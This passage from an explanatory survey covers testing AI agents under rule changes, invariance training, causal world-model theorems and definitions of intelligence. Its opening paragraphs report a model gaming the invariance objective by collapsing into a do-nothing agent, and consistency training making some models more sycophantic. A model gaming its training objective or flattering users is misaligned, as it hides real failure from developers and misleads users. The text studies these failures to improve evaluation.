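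The training formula for invariance shows how this can happen. If y₀ is the model's list of probabilities for the possible answers before a change and y₁ is the list afterwards, training minimises

−Σₖ y₀[k] log y₁[k].

A model that is certain of the same answer before and after the change gets a perfect score of zero, even if it gives that answer to every question. Training therefore rewards the model for behaving like the do-nothing agent. Mixing ordinary examples with the tests prevented such collapses and improved performance on the kinds of test that Luz de Araujo and Roth had held back.

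A model can also fail more subtly, by learning to ignore a whole class of information. It should not change its answer just because a user prefers another one, but it should when the user points out a real mistake. The title of *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) describes this problem, in which the model follows cues less without learning which ones deserve attention. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent, also cites an experiment by Africa and Mani in which such training made some specially built models more sycophantic. Invariance training therefore needs directional examples in which the answer should change.

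Once an agent has trained on a relation, passing it is much weaker evidence of how the agent will handle other changes. Blüml and colleagues think that an agent that can solve enough variations of a game is probably pursuing the intended goal, but only if it trained on the original game alone. They recommend keeping some variations out of training.

Developers can sensibly train an agent on some relations and keep others in reserve, but the reserve should contain whole families of change. If an agent trains with red, green and blue walls, a test with yellow walls mainly checks whether it has learned to handle colours. Passing a test that moves the exit or changes the length of each step is better evidence that it has learned the task. The reserve loses its value when developers use its results to adjust the agent, so they need to replace it from time to time. Kaur suggests that independent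 organisations should keep such tests and control access to them.

### What an agent must know to handle every change

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) showed that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. A causal model describes which variables affect which others, and with what probabilities. In Pong, the ball and the opponent's paddle move together, but a causal model also includes the fact that the paddle follows the ball. It therefore predicts that freezing the paddle will not affect the ball.

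The proof recovers the model from the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent can send a parcel by rail, which is always worth 0.6, or by road, which is worth 1 if the road is open and 0 if it is closed. The road is normally open with probability p. The tester now closes it on an extra, randomly chosen share q of days and tells the agent the value of q. Road is the better choice as long as

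(1 − q)p > 0.6.

If an agent that always makes the best choice switches to rail at q = 0.25, then p must be 0.6/0.75, or 0.8. An agent with a regret of up to 0.03 might switch too early or too late, so from the same switching point we could only conclude that p is between 0.76 and 0.84. Richens and Everitt can reconstruct the causal relations among all the variables that affect the result by combining changes to different variables.

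The theorem has demanding assumptions:

- The agent has low regret under every possible mixture of changes to individual variables, including variables it can't observe.
- The agent knows which change has occurred. This makes its task easier, so an agent that has to work out the change for itself needs at least as much knowledge.
- The agent's decision affects its reward but not the environment. This covers the parcel example but not a maze, where each step changes the agent's position. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites later work that extends the result to decisions that do affect the environment.
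- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves, each variable has a finite number of values, and the description of the environment includes every common cause.

There are also rare exceptions, such as an environment in which changing a variable affects how widely the results vary but not their average.

A finite set of tests can't meet the first assumption, because there are infinitely many mixtures. If the tester tries only q = 0.2 and q = 0.3, and the best possible agent changes its choice somewhere between them, p could be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.86. More tests of this road would narrow that range but give no information about a bridge that the tester never closed. Richens and Everitt expect that doing well under a smaller set of changes still requires some causal knowledge, though less than the full model.

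Passing metamorphic tests also doesn't guarantee low regret. One valid directional relation is that closing the road more often should never make the agent switch from rail to road. An agent that always chooses rail satisfies this relation without knowing anything about the road, but at q = 0 its regret is 0.2 if the road is open 80% of the time.

### Agents that can achieve many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for agents that pursue many goals under the same rules. Here the world model is a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The goals can have several stages, such as finding a key, opening a door and then reaching an exit.

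Imagine that an agent can choose between two goals: having a door open at most 20 times in 50 pushes, or having it open more than 20 times. Its choice shows which result it can achieve more reliably. By moving the dividing line from 20 to other numbers, the tester can estimate the probability P that a push opens the door. If the agent can handle goals with up to k stages, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, the error in the estimate is at most

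√(2P(1 − P) / ((k − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error is about 11 percentage points with 50 stages and 1 point with 5,000. The bound is uninformative when k = 1. Richens and colleagues proved separately that an agent can be perfect at goals it must achieve in a single step while its choices reveal nothing about these probabilities.

This theorem also assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent must see the whole state and always make the same choice in the same circumstances. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state or choose partly at random.

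Passing a few tests can't establish that the agent meets the required standard on every relevant goal. The method may still work when the agent falls short of that standard. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely on some goals, yet the researchers could still recover a model with a low average error. This is encouraging, though the environment was tiny compared with those that most agents face.

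Testing an agent on many goals cannot replace testing it under changed rules. Richens and colleagues showed that adapting to a new environment requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in the original one. An agent can predict perfectly how two variables change together without knowing which one affects the other. Those predictions are enough to achieve any goal under the original rules, but not to predict what happens when a tester forces one of the variables to change.

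Both theorems show that an agent's choices contain enough information to build a model, but not that the agent uses such a model to plan. An accurate model is also useful for almost any aim, so having one doesn't guarantee that an agent will pursue the intended aim in situations the tests didn't cover.

### Two definitions of generality

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They measure it by adding up an agent's expected reward in every environment that a computer could simulate:

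Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

Here V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of policy π in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ. Simple environments therefore count for much more than complicated ones. Nobody can calculate the full sum, partly because there is no general method for finding the shortest program.

A rule-change test covers a tiny part of this sum, usually a group of very similar environments, and can measure how often an agent succeeds in them. An agent could do very well in that group and still have a low total. It could also have a high total but fail in a complicated environment that matters to its users.

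François Chollet, who created the first ARC benchmark, defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and how different the new tasks are. On this view, a high score alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can often increase a system's skill with more training data.

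The two definitions treat training on the tests differently. Suppose two agents do equally well under every rule change, but one trained on thousands of similar changes and the other only on the original rules. Legg and Hutter's measure gives both agents the same credit for those results, while Chollet's gives more to the second because it needed less experience.

| What the definition includes | What a rule-change test can measure |
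|---|---|
| Success in many environments (Legg and Hutter) | The success rate on a known distribution of changes |
| Every environment a computer could simulate (Legg and Hutter) | Only the few that the tester tries |
| Skill at new tasks (Chollet) | The score immediately after an unfamiliar change |
| Efficient learning (Chollet) | How much practice the agent needs to recover, if it can keep learning |
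| Built-in knowledge and past experience (Chollet) | Nothing, unless the tester knows how the developer built and trained the agent |

Most of the Atari tests described earlier used fixed policies, so they measured how well existing skills worked after a change but not how efficiently the agents could learn. *Learn2Play Bench* comes closer to Chollet's definition because its agents can improve over several attempts. But a tester who doesn't know what a language model trained on can't tell how much of its success comes from learning quickly and how much from having seen similar games.
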